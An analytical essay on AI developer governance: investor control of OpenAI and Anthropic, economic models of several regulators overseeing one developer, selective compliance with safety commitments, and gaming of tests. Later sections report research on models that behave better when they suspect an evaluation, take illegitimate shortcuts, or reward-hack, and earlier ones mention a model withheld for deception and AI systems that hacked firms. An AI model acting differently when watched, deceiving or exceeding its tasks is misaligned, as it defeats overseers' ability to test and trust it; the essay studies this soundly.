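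Investors do not seem to mind losing votes as much as this suggests. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can probably insist on more votes, so the votes may not have caused the better returns. Most of those founders also wanted profit as much as their shareholders did, so they are an imperfect comparison for a trust with a public mission.

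Anthropic's shares sold above the expected range even though buyers got almost no control. SoftBank paid in full after the nonprofit kept control of OpenAI, and it invested more the following year, but it had earlier been willing to withhold $20 billion over how OpenAI divided its profits. These examples cover only two companies, during a period when investors badly wanted shares in AI, but they suggest that capping profits reduces a developer's funding more than limiting investors' votes does.

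Weiss doubts that such structures do enough good to justify even a modest cost. A profit cap has little effect on a technology company that invested to get early access to models, or on an investor that can profit through other dealings with the developer. It may even backfire, because stricter safety standards can require giving up money now for the sake of the company's later value, and an investor with a limited share of future gains has less reason to do that.

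Weiss also distinguishes conflicts of interest from competence. Outsiders with no money at stake may be less tempted to hide a danger, but they know less than the founders and may not notice it. Anthropic's trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A computer scientist chairs OpenAI's committee, though Not For Private Gain warned that the committee will need enough resources to be effective.

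According to Weiss, public benefit status adds little, because directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it will benefit shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. This argument is persuasive for ordinary precautions, because preventing a scandal usually pays. It is weaker where the harm falls on strangers and the company would never have to pay for it. California's term for OpenAI goes further than the ordinary rule, because it forbids directors to consider shareholders' finances in safety decisions.

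### One model withheld and one promise withdrawn

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the Wall Street Journal, the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up whatever the model would have earned that autumn, which is some evidence that investors' demand for new products doesn't determine every decision.

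It is less clear that investors wanted this particular launch. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. OpenAI's systems had already hacked Hugging Face, and another incident could have brought lawsuits, fines and lost customers. A long-term shareholder might have made the same choice as the safety staff. The delay may also have done OpenAI little harm, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision would be stronger evidence of independence if the safety committee had overruled managers who wanted to go ahead.

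In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development even if its competitors did not. It later took the same position in its prospectus. As Mowshowitz summarises it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not others do, but thinks that slowing down is useful only if the whole industry does it. In the prospectus, Anthropic also makes AI that helps to build better AI the core of its business plan, and warns that without such AI it will lose to its rivals.

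Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, cited the February decision when it organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

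Pressure from investors could explain the change, since a company that pauses alone loses customers and soon has trouble raising money. But a developer with no investors might have done the same if it believed that its rivals would continue and that its own pause would prevent nothing. The change came in February, when Anthropic was months away from selling shares to the public, but the Pentagon also threatened to blacklist it that month, so the timing doesn't show whether investors caused it. The trust already existed and did not prevent the change, but the trustees may have agreed with Anthropic's reasoning.

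To isolate the influence of investors, a researcher would need to compare two developers with similar models, customers and regulators, only one of which depended on new capital. Google is perhaps the closest to being independent of new capital, because it can pay for much of its AI work out of advertising profits. But it has its own shareholders and an advertising business to protect, so its decisions could differ from Anthropic's for several other reasons.

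## When several regulators oversee the same developer

Delaware and California wanted similar terms from OpenAI and announced them a day apart. Authorities that oversee the same developer don't always agree so closely, and even when they do, they may get less from it than a single authority would. One cause is that the developer knows what its safety work costs and the authorities don't.

### A developer that knows its own costs

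*A complete characterization of equilibria in an intrinsic common agency screening game* (Martimort, Semenov and Stole, 2018) studies principals who can all see what the agent does but not what that costs the agent. Its example is a polluting utility. An environmental agency wants the utility to produce less and a utility commission wants it to produce more, but only the utility knows its production costs. The utility has to deal with both regulators or close down.

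The theory is easiest to follow with only two possible costs, as in *A Complete Characterization of Equilibria in Common Agency Screening Games* (Martimort, Semenov and Stole, 2016). The example below uses the paper's numbers but replaces a utility's output with an AI developer's safety testing. Each unit of testing costs the developer either 1 or 5, and the regulators think there is a 20% chance that the cost is low. Together they value q units of testing at 8q − ½q², so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. They compensate the developer for testing, perhaps through lower fees or quicker approvals.

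If the regulators knew the developer's costs, they would ask for more testing until another unit was worth only what it cost, which would mean 7 units from a low-cost developer and 3 from a high-cost one. But if they don't know, a low-cost developer can claim that its costs are high, do 3 units of testing, receive 15, spend 3 and keep 12. To prevent this, the regulators have to let a low-cost developer keep a profit of 4 for every unit they would require of a high-cost one. Economists call this profit an information rent.

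A single regulator reduces the rent by asking less of a high-cost developer. It stops at 2 units. At that point, another unit would bring a net gain of 1 if the developer's costs are high (80% probability) and add 4 to the rent if they are low (20% probability), so the expected gain and the expected increase in rent are both 0.8.

Two regulators acting separately cut the requirement further. At 2 units, each receives only half of the net gain from the last unit, but a regulator that reduces its own offer keeps the whole saving in rent. Per unit, it loses 0.4 on average and saves 0.8. Both therefore keep cutting until the requirement reaches 1 unit. With n regulators, it settles where

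S′(q) = θ₂ + n(θ₂ − θ₁)ν/(1 − ν).

Here S′(q) is the value of one more unit to all the regulators together, θ₁ and θ₂ are the low and high costs, and ν is the probability of a low cost.

| | Testing if costs are high | Testing if costs are low | Low-cost developer's profit | Regulators' joint expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators know the cost | 3 | 7 | 0 | 8.5 |
| One regulator | 2 | 7 | 8 | 6.5 |
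| Two separate regulators | 1 | 7 | 4 | 6.1 |
| Three separate regulators | 0 | 7 | 0 | 4.9 |

Adding regulators benefits no one in the table. A low-cost developer earns less, a high-cost one does less testing, and the regulators gain less in total. As with hidden action, these losses can occur even when the regulators agree. In a menu auction, where nothing is hidden, the developer instead profits from competition among its principals.

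The table shows the best outcome for the regulators when rewards change gradually with the amount of testing. The regulators can sometimes do better by accepting only certain amounts and punishing anything else severely. Two regulators can then barely sustain the 2 units they would have chosen together, though three still can't.

Martimort and colleagues found a similar benefit from a minimum requirement when the cost can be anything from 1 to 5. With gradual rewards, two regulators ask for no testing from a developer whose cost is above about 3.3. The equilibrium that is best for the regulators has a minimum of 1 unit of testing, which applies to every developer with a cost above 3. So a fixed minimum may work better than a sliding scale when several regulators oversee the same AI developer. The result also casts doubt on Laffont and Tirole's conclusion that managers who answer to both shareholders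 and regulators have weaker incentives. Martimort and colleagues called that conclusion fragile because it depends on gradual rewards.

AI regulators seldom pay for testing, so the compensation in the example corresponds instead to what a developer earns by complying, which is its sales in the regulator's market minus fees and fines. The regulators then have to judge how much of those earnings they can use up with costly requirements before the developer leaves, and only the developer knows that amount.

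### Demands that help or hinder each other

Both regulators in the example want the same testing, but real regulators usually have their own requirements. It matters a great deal whether meeting one requirement makes another cheaper to meet. For example, a developer that has documented a test for dangerous capabilities can send much the same file to several governments. Such demands reinforce each other, but one government's leniency can also lead others to be lenient. If it stops asking for the test, the others' requirement becomes more expensive to meet.

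Other demands compete for the same staff. A team that spends a month answering questions about privacy can't spend that month looking for dangerous behaviour. In Carrasco's model of two projects, this competition made regulators stricter, because a regulator that asked for less would lose effort to the other. A developer might still exploit the competition by telling each regulator that the other's demands have used up its staff. Regulators that share information are harder to fool, since a developer that calls a test too expensive in one country won't be very convincing if it already runs the test in another.

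A company can also play regulators off against each other by choosing which ones oversee it. This is difficult for an AI developer, because a government can regulate what the developer sells in its country, wherever the developer is based. But the developer can launch first where the rules are lightest and let customers elsewhere complain about the delay.

Some regulators affect a developer without overseeing it directly. The EU's AI Act sets different requirements for companies that provide general-purpose models and companies that build applications on them. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a model of such a supply chain, which its writer developed with Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari. If a regulator sets a safety requirement for the application company alone, and that requirement is no stricter than what the companies would have done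 anyway, the model developer may cut its own safety spending by more than the application company adds.

Suitable requirements for both an AI developer and the company that uses its technology in a product can make the product safer, because each company knows that the other has to contribute. A health regulator that sets a low standard for medical software could therefore reduce safety work at an AI developer it has never dealt with, unless another regulator sets a standard for the developer.

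### Too few audits or too many

Regulators could reduce the information rent by finding out what safety work costs, but each would prefer that another regulator paid to find out. *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard, 2009) models two legislative principals, such as congressional committees, that both value the same project by a government agency. Either can pay for an audit that may reveal how much of the project's cost is beyond the agency's control, and both learn the result. If the audit succeeds, the agency makes the first-best effort, as it would under a single, fully informed overseer. If neither principal learns the true cost, the agency makes less effort than it would under one uninformed overseer.

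Suppose an audit of an AI developer always succeeds, costs 15 and is worth 10 to each of two regulators. Together they would gain 20, but neither will pay 15 for a benefit of 10, so neither does the audit. If it cost less than 10, one of them would pay for it, and if it cost more than 20, it wouldn't be worth doing. Publicity can solve the problem, because a regulator that gained another 6 from headlines about its audit would value it at 16 and go ahead.

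Gailmard also found that more effective audits can leave the overseers worse off. Suppose discovering the true cost is still worth 10 to each regulator, but an audit costs 2.2 and succeeds only 60% of the time. A second audit raises the chance of success to 84%, which is worth 2.4 to the regulator paying for it. Both regulators therefore audit, and their joint gain after costs is 12.4. If a better method succeeds 70% of the time, a second audit raises the chance to 91%. That is worth only 2.1, less than the audit costs, so one regulator stops auditing and the joint gain falls to 11.8.

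The same temptation exists when regulators look for dangers instead of costs. The UK's AI Security Institute paid for the expert work that found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5, and any other government could read about it for free, so some governments may decide they don't need their own institute.

*Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm* (Caro Burnett and Carrasco, 2011) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about monitoring. In its model, a firm's manager can work to reduce a project's cost or inflate it for private gain, for example by buying overpriced supplies from a relative's company. Two regulators can monitor for such self-dealing and set cost targets. If they don't coordinate, they monitor more but accept higher costs, and the manager works less hard to reduce them.

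In this model, monitoring also shrinks the information rent, because a manager who can't get away with self-dealing finds it easier to put effort into cutting costs. Each regulator counts the whole reduction in rent as its own gain, so each monitors heavily. Because monitoring and strict targets both discourage self-dealing, the regulators then relax the targets. In the main example, self-dealing was lower than under a single regulator if the two regulators chose their monitoring separately, but higher if they coordinated monitoring but not payments.

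The models differ mainly in what a second regulator's monitoring adds. In Gailmard's, everyone learns the answer from one successful audit, so another is largely wasted. Caro Burnett and Carrasco assume that each regulator's monitoring makes the other's more useful. Two governments that test an AI system for the same jailbreak are probably closer to Gailmard's case. Where Caro Burnett and Carrasco's model fits, a developer could receive many requests for documents while facing fairly lax safety standards.

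### Bank supervisors who took turns

US banking provides something close to an experiment in shared oversight, though nobody has comparable data on AI developers. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared how state and federal supervisors rated the same banks under the same rules. Banks can partly choose their supervisors, so a simple comparison might only show that weak banks prefer lenient ones. Under a system that resulted from the Riegle Act of 1994, however, state and federal supervisors took turns examining many state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. Because the timetable didn't depend on a bank's condition, a persistent gap in ratings should reflect differences between the supervisors.

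The study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010. Each produced a rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. Federal supervisors consistently rated banks more harshly than state supervisors did, by about a third of the standard deviation of a bank's own rating over time. Federal supervisors made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse, while state supervisors made 55% of upgrades. The gap in ratings was widest for the quality of management, where examiners probably have the most discretion.

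When it was the federal regulator's turn to supervise them, banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits. Each additional quarter of federal supervision moved these measures by 3% to 5% of their usual variation within a bank. There was also some evidence that banks adjusted their accounts before federal examiners arrived. An AI developer could do something similar if it knew which authority would test its next model.

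State supervisors were more lenient when the local economy was weak, and local unemployment explained more of their leniency than any other factor in the study. Shortages of staff and money also mattered, but Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks. California may be similarly tempted to go easy on AI developers because it has an interest in keeping their jobs in the state. It showed that interest when it insisted on keeping OpenAI's headquarters, though this doesn't prove it will be lenient.

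Before state and federal supervisors began taking turns, both examined each bank in every period. Supervision became more lenient after the change, which suggests that a strict supervisor can have more effect when it is always present. New banks also appeared more often in states whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones.

CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, objected strongly to an earlier draft, arguing that state and federal examiners consult each other so closely that a rating seldom belongs to only one of them. This fairly describes how examinations work, but consultation would more likely narrow the gap between state and federal ratings than create it. CSBS also objected that a harsher rating isn't necessarily more accurate. This is a better point, because the ratings alone can't show which examiners were right. The later version offers some evidence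 for the federal side. Banks that state supervisors had treated more leniently were more likely to end up in severe distress, and states with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures.

The banks were small, with average assets of $95 million to $160 million in 1996, depending on the type of bank. Regulators may give a few enormous AI companies more individual attention. But the study is good evidence that two authorities can enforce the same rule very differently, so a list of the laws that apply to a developer shows only part of the pressure on it.

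### US states and the federal government

Two demands conflict only if the developer cannot satisfy both. In many cases it can, either with one course of action that meets both demands or by offering different products in different places.

California's and New York's AI safety laws mostly duplicate each other. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, requires incident reports within 72 hours. A developer that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines and can reuse much of the work.

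The federal government has opposed many state AI laws. President Trump's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. But the order did not tell developers to stop complying, and a president can't repeal a state's law. A developer can therefore follow California's AI laws without disobeying the federal government. The conflict is between the governments, over which of them may regulate AI. The federal government was itself divided, as the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

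If a federal law forbade what a state required, developers would face a true conflict, but only until a court ruled, because valid federal law overrides state law. Until then, a company that expects the court to strike down a requirement has a reason to wait rather than spend much on meeting it.

Feng's *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026) describes how two principals can divide the work instead of competing over it. One offers a short menu of broad regimes, and the other adapts the details within whichever regime the agent picks. In one of Feng's examples, a federal regulator sets the regime and state agencies use local discretion. The result applies most cleanly when each principal cares only about its own part of the outcome. This condition is doubtful for AI, because a model released under one state's rules can do harm in another.

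### The June 2026 order on foreign access

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

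The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, which it had launched three days earlier. The government had some of the hidden information in this case, whereas in the theory only the developer has any.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, explained that enforcing a nationality rule selectively was impractical on a cloud service that many customers share. If the order had applied only to users abroad, Anthropic could probably have blocked them by location and kept its American business. But location doesn't distinguish a French engineer in Chicago from an American colleague there. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that foreign staff might reach a model through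 company software that sends requests to it.

One country's order therefore had the effect of a worldwide ban. It conflicted with what customers wanted, including American customers whom the government did not want to cut off. It did not put Anthropic in conflict with other regulators, since none appears to have required the company to supply those models. The order may have made Fable 5's safeguards harder to strengthen, because any foreign employees who could have helped lost access too.

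Less than four months earlier, the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for restricting Claude too much. The June order apparently arose from the opposite worry, that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. A developer can meet both demands by selling different products to different customers. Anthropic was already doing this to some extent with Mythos 5, which was the same underlying model as Fable 5 with certain safeguards removed and was available only to a limited group. But separate products would not have settled the Pentagon dispute, because Anthropic objected to two of the uses the Pentagon wanted.

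The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The order had lasted 18 days. If it had lasted longer, Anthropic might have found it worthwhile to verify users' nationality and restore Americans' access. Separate products cost money to build and maintain, so whether a developer offers them depends on how long it expects the rules to differ and how much business is at stake.

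### European and American inquiries

OpenAI and Anthropic also face scrutiny from European and US regulators under different laws. The European Commission has been considering formal investigations into whether the companies broke the AI Act, over the AI systems that hacked Hugging Face and other firms. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed both companies to determine whether they treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, in possible violation of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

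So far the inquiries seem to duplicate each other more than they conflict. A developer can give both authorities the same incident logs, and either authority might leave the other to do the expensive technical work, as in Gailmard's model. Any penalties would add up, though, and neither authority chooses the total. A developer may also become less candid if what it admits to one authority could help the other build a case.

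If the two authorities order changes, the developer may be able to make some of them in only one market. It could withdraw a model from Europe, for instance, or change what it tells American consumers. Changes to how it trains or contains a model are harder to confine, because the same model usually serves every market. The developer would then follow the stricter authority's requirements in both markets, unless it thought a separate European model was worth the cost.

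An order like the one in June could put US and EU requirements in conflict. The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses to let it evaluate a model, while a US order could forbid the developer to give any foreign national access. Unless the Commission sent American evaluators or the US government granted an exception, the developer would have to disobey one of them. This did not happen in 2026 because the US restrictions ended on 30 June, before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August.

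## Selective compliance with rules and commitments

Selective compliance means fulfilling the duties that are easy, or that somebody checks, while neglecting others that also apply. The developer could meet every requirement and keep every promise it has made, but does only some of this. This happens much more often than having to choose between obeying an American order and obeying a European one, which few developers will ever face.

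### When it pays to comply

Suppose a regulator has a chance p of catching a breach and fines the developer F when it does. Complying costs c, and other principals would pay the developer b for the breach, for example by buying a model that it should have held back. A developer that cares only about its average earnings complies if

pF ≥ c + b.

In this invented example, the developer has four duties, and the fine for breaching any of them is 10. It must report its test results and publish a safety framework, which sets out how it will identify and manage severe risks. It must secure its model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who steals them can run it. It must also delay any model that fails its tests. A delay costs 4 directly and another 5 in lost rewards from customers and investors.

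| Duty | Cost, including lost rewards | Chance of being caught | Expected fine | Does the developer comply? | Chance of being caught that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | 0.5 | 100% | 10 | Yes | 5% |
| Report test results | 2 | 30% | 3 | Yes | 20% |
| Secure the weights | 6 | 10% | 1 | No | 60% |
| Delay a failed model | 9 | 50% | 5 | No | 90% |

The developer publishes a framework and reports its results, but it leaves the weights poorly protected and launches the failed model. Doubling the fine from 10 to 20 raises the expected fine for that launch to 10, so the developer delays the launch. It still doesn't secure the weights, because the chance of being caught is 10% and the expected fine is only 2. At that rate, the fine would have to reach 60 before the developer secured them. Checking security 70% of the time would work with the original fine of 10,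 because the expected fine would then be 7.

Other principals can also give the developer more reason to fulfill a duty. If customers would pay 5 more for a developer with well-protected weights, the net cost of security would fall to 1, and even the 10% check would be enough to make the developer comply.

The example assumes that the regulator can fine each breach separately. If it can collect at most 10 for all breaches together, the developer complies even less. The developer is already likely to be fined for launching the failed model, and once it has paid the maximum, it cannot be fined more for failing to report its test results. If the checks are independent, failing to report adds only 1.35 to the expected fine. Reporting costs 2, so the developer publishes its framework and does nothing else.

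Real developers may comply more often than this because their managers want to obey the law or keep their word. Those managers may also misjudge the chance of being caught. But the rule shows why a company's record on one duty can be a poor predictor of its record on another.

Selective compliance can take at least four forms. A company can sign some commitments and decline others. It can do the part of a duty that outsiders see and skimp on the rest. It can prepare its models for a known test without making them safer in general, or it can move an activity somewhere the rule doesn't apply.

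### Who signed the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI let companies choose which commitments to make. Independent experts wrote it to help developers comply with the AI Act. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are meant for every provider of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is relevant only to the few that provide the most advanced models.

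*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, and no Chinese companies were on the list. TechInformed reported that Meta thought the code set Europe "down the wrong path", and that xAI criticized the chapters it rejected for "overreach".

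A provider that declines to sign the EU code of practice must still comply with the AI Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate compliance in some other way. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. They could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

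Those benefits encourage signing but could also weaken the reason to comply afterwards. Suppose signing reduces the fine in the example from 10 to 8, and the chance that test reports are checked from 30% to 20%. The expected fine for not reporting falls from 3 to 1.6, which is less than the cost of reporting, so the developer would sign and then stop reporting. The code could instead strengthen the reason to comply if its detailed commitments make a breach easier to prove. Both effects are inferences, and it is too early to measure either because the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026.

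xAI's choice doesn't fit a simple story about cost. The transparency chapter comes with a ready-made form, whereas the safety chapter asks for state-of-the-art management of severe risks. If xAI had wanted the cheapest promises, it would probably have signed the transparency chapter. It may have worried more about what the copyright chapter would mean for its training data, or it may have agreed with the safety chapter. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) noted that companies that decline to sign give up the legal certainty, so xAI's partial signature had a price.

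### Promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. There was no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises and no penalty for breaking them.

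*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each. The scores are based only on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum publishes guidance that helps its members keep such commitments, but its members are also among the largest developers and have more staff to write public documents.

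The individual indicators show a gap between the easily visible part of a promise and the rest.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Share information on risks through a forum | 7 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test models internally for dangerous behaviour | 7 |
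| Cover every risk named in the commitment | 2 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Wang and colleagues thought market forces clearly encouraged this. A list of the ways a model failed its safety tests is less useful to customers and may put some of them off. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum just by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

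These figures count only public evidence of compliance. A company scored 0 if it had published nothing relevant or if its documents were not convincing, so a company that kept a promise but said nothing about it got the same score as one that ignored the promise. Any of the zeros could reflect only a failure to disclose, so actual compliance could be anywhere from 53% to 100%. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish this evidence.

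A low score is stronger evidence of neglect for some commitments than for others. The companies scored 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half of them scored zero. A reward scheme only works if outsiders know about it, so a company with no public scheme most likely has none. A detailed description of how a company protects its model weights could help a thief, so the low score for that commitment is much weaker evidence of neglect.

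The weight-security score itself is also somewhat uncertain. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results, both of which are low. The averages differ because the paper lists Palantir, a data-analysis company, among the companies that scored 0% but gives it 100% in the detailed table.

The scores can also be too generous. The highest, 92%, was for watermarking audio and images so people can tell AI made them. Many companies received full marks because they had no models that produced audio or images. The eight companies that had such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

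The scores also do not show whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour. Wang and colleagues did not compare behaviour before and after signing, and some companies would have tested their models anyway. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better.

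### The AI Safety Index

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a newer and broader assessment that covers nine companies and relies on expert judgement instead of yes-or-no scores. It used evidence available by 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

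The table combines some of the grades with the companies' choices about the EU code.

| Company | Parts of the EU code signed | Overall | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All | C+ | B+ | B− | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | All | C | B− | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | All | C | B− | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | None | D+ | D+ | C− | D+ | F |
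| Z.ai | None | D− | D | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | D− | D | D− | F | F |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | F | D | D | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | None | F | D− | F | F | F |
| Mistral | All | F | D− | F | F | F |

Whether a company signed the code is a poor predictor of its grade. Mistral signed the whole code and came last, even though signing was one of the 37 indicators and counted in its favour. Meta signed none of it and came fourth. xAI signed only the safety chapter and got an F overall.

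Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received their best grade for information sharing and their worst for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. These grades are consistent with companies doing the visible part of safety work first. But a developer that tried equally hard in both areas might also do worse in existential safety, because nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably.

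Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. The reviewers recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leaders overrule its internal safety advisory group. xAI had no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to the decision whether to release a model. The developer in the numerical example also publishes a framework and still launches a model that failed its tests.

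Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. The compliance rule predicts that a pledge like this will be among the first that companies abandon, because no regulator fines them for abandoning it and keeping it could mean giving up more revenue and investment than any other promise requires.

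The Index shares the main weakness of the White House study. The institute acknowledged that it often can't tell whether a company does little or discloses little, and that it can't check what companies report about themselves. It could not assess spending on weight security because companies rarely disclose it. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. These five companies also received the highest grades, perhaps partly because they gave the reviewers more information.

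The experts could also weigh the indicators in each area as they liked, and the institute kept their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. Two of the indicators reward companies for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A developer could reasonably decline both and still be careful with its models.

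### Preparing for the test

When a regulator rewards a good test result, a developer can work on the result instead of on safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this whenever the test leaves out something important. Meta's testing of 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a commercial ranking, is an example, but there is much less public evidence of developers doing the same with safety tests.

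To detect the problem, an outsider has to see both the quality that a test measures and the quality that it misses. Researchers have been able to do this for US nursing homes, for which the federal government began publishing report cards nationwide in 2002. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that the homes improved on the measures of care that appeared on the cards and got worse on measures that did not, so someone who saw only the cards would have concluded that care was getting better.

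A similar study of AI developers would need safety metrics that someone collects but doesn't publish or reward companies for. It would also need to follow the same companies before and after a test became important to regulators. The White House study and the AI Safety Index can't supply this evidence because they mostly record what companies choose to show.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea to AI systems. In their model, the agent is the AI and the principal is its designer. The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several kinds of quality, only some of which the designer evaluates. If wᵢ is the true value of quality i and rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, the agent behaves as if quality i were worth

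λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

when the designer evaluates it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ when the designer doesn't. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour.

Suppose two kinds of quality are each worth 1, and the evaluation covers only one of them, with a weight of 1. If λ is ½, the agent treats the evaluated kind as worth 1 and the other as worth ½. If each kind rises with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated kind, although an even split would be best.

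Wang and Huang conclude that such distortion is inevitable, but this assumes that effort on one kind of quality never improves another. If practising for a test also makes an AI system safer elsewhere, the distortion will be smaller and may disappear. Wang and Huang's model is about AI systems, so applying it to a developer is a further inference. It still suggests a useful measurement, because they propose estimating λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation.

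### Models that suspect a test

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In these situations, an AI system working on a long task comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had trained them to look good.

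Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was about shifted the results substantially, in one direction when the description was right and in the other when it was wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. A safety test can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is.

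At least one newer model seems to behave differently when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice called the work very tentative. The comparison covers a single task and a single added line, which peralice chose because it had seemed the most telling change to the instructions in earlier experiments.

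A difference of this size would matter to an inspector. If Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, an inspector would have about a 98% chance of catching it at least once in ten attempts at the task. At 7%, the chance would be about 52%. A model that behaves better under inspection therefore lowers p in the compliance rule, even if its developer does nothing to hide the problem.

Models can suspect a test even when their instructions don't mention one. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That makes it hard to know what the model would do if it believed nobody was testing it. But the model may not have acted on that possibility, and a model that always suspects a test might behave just as carefully in real use.

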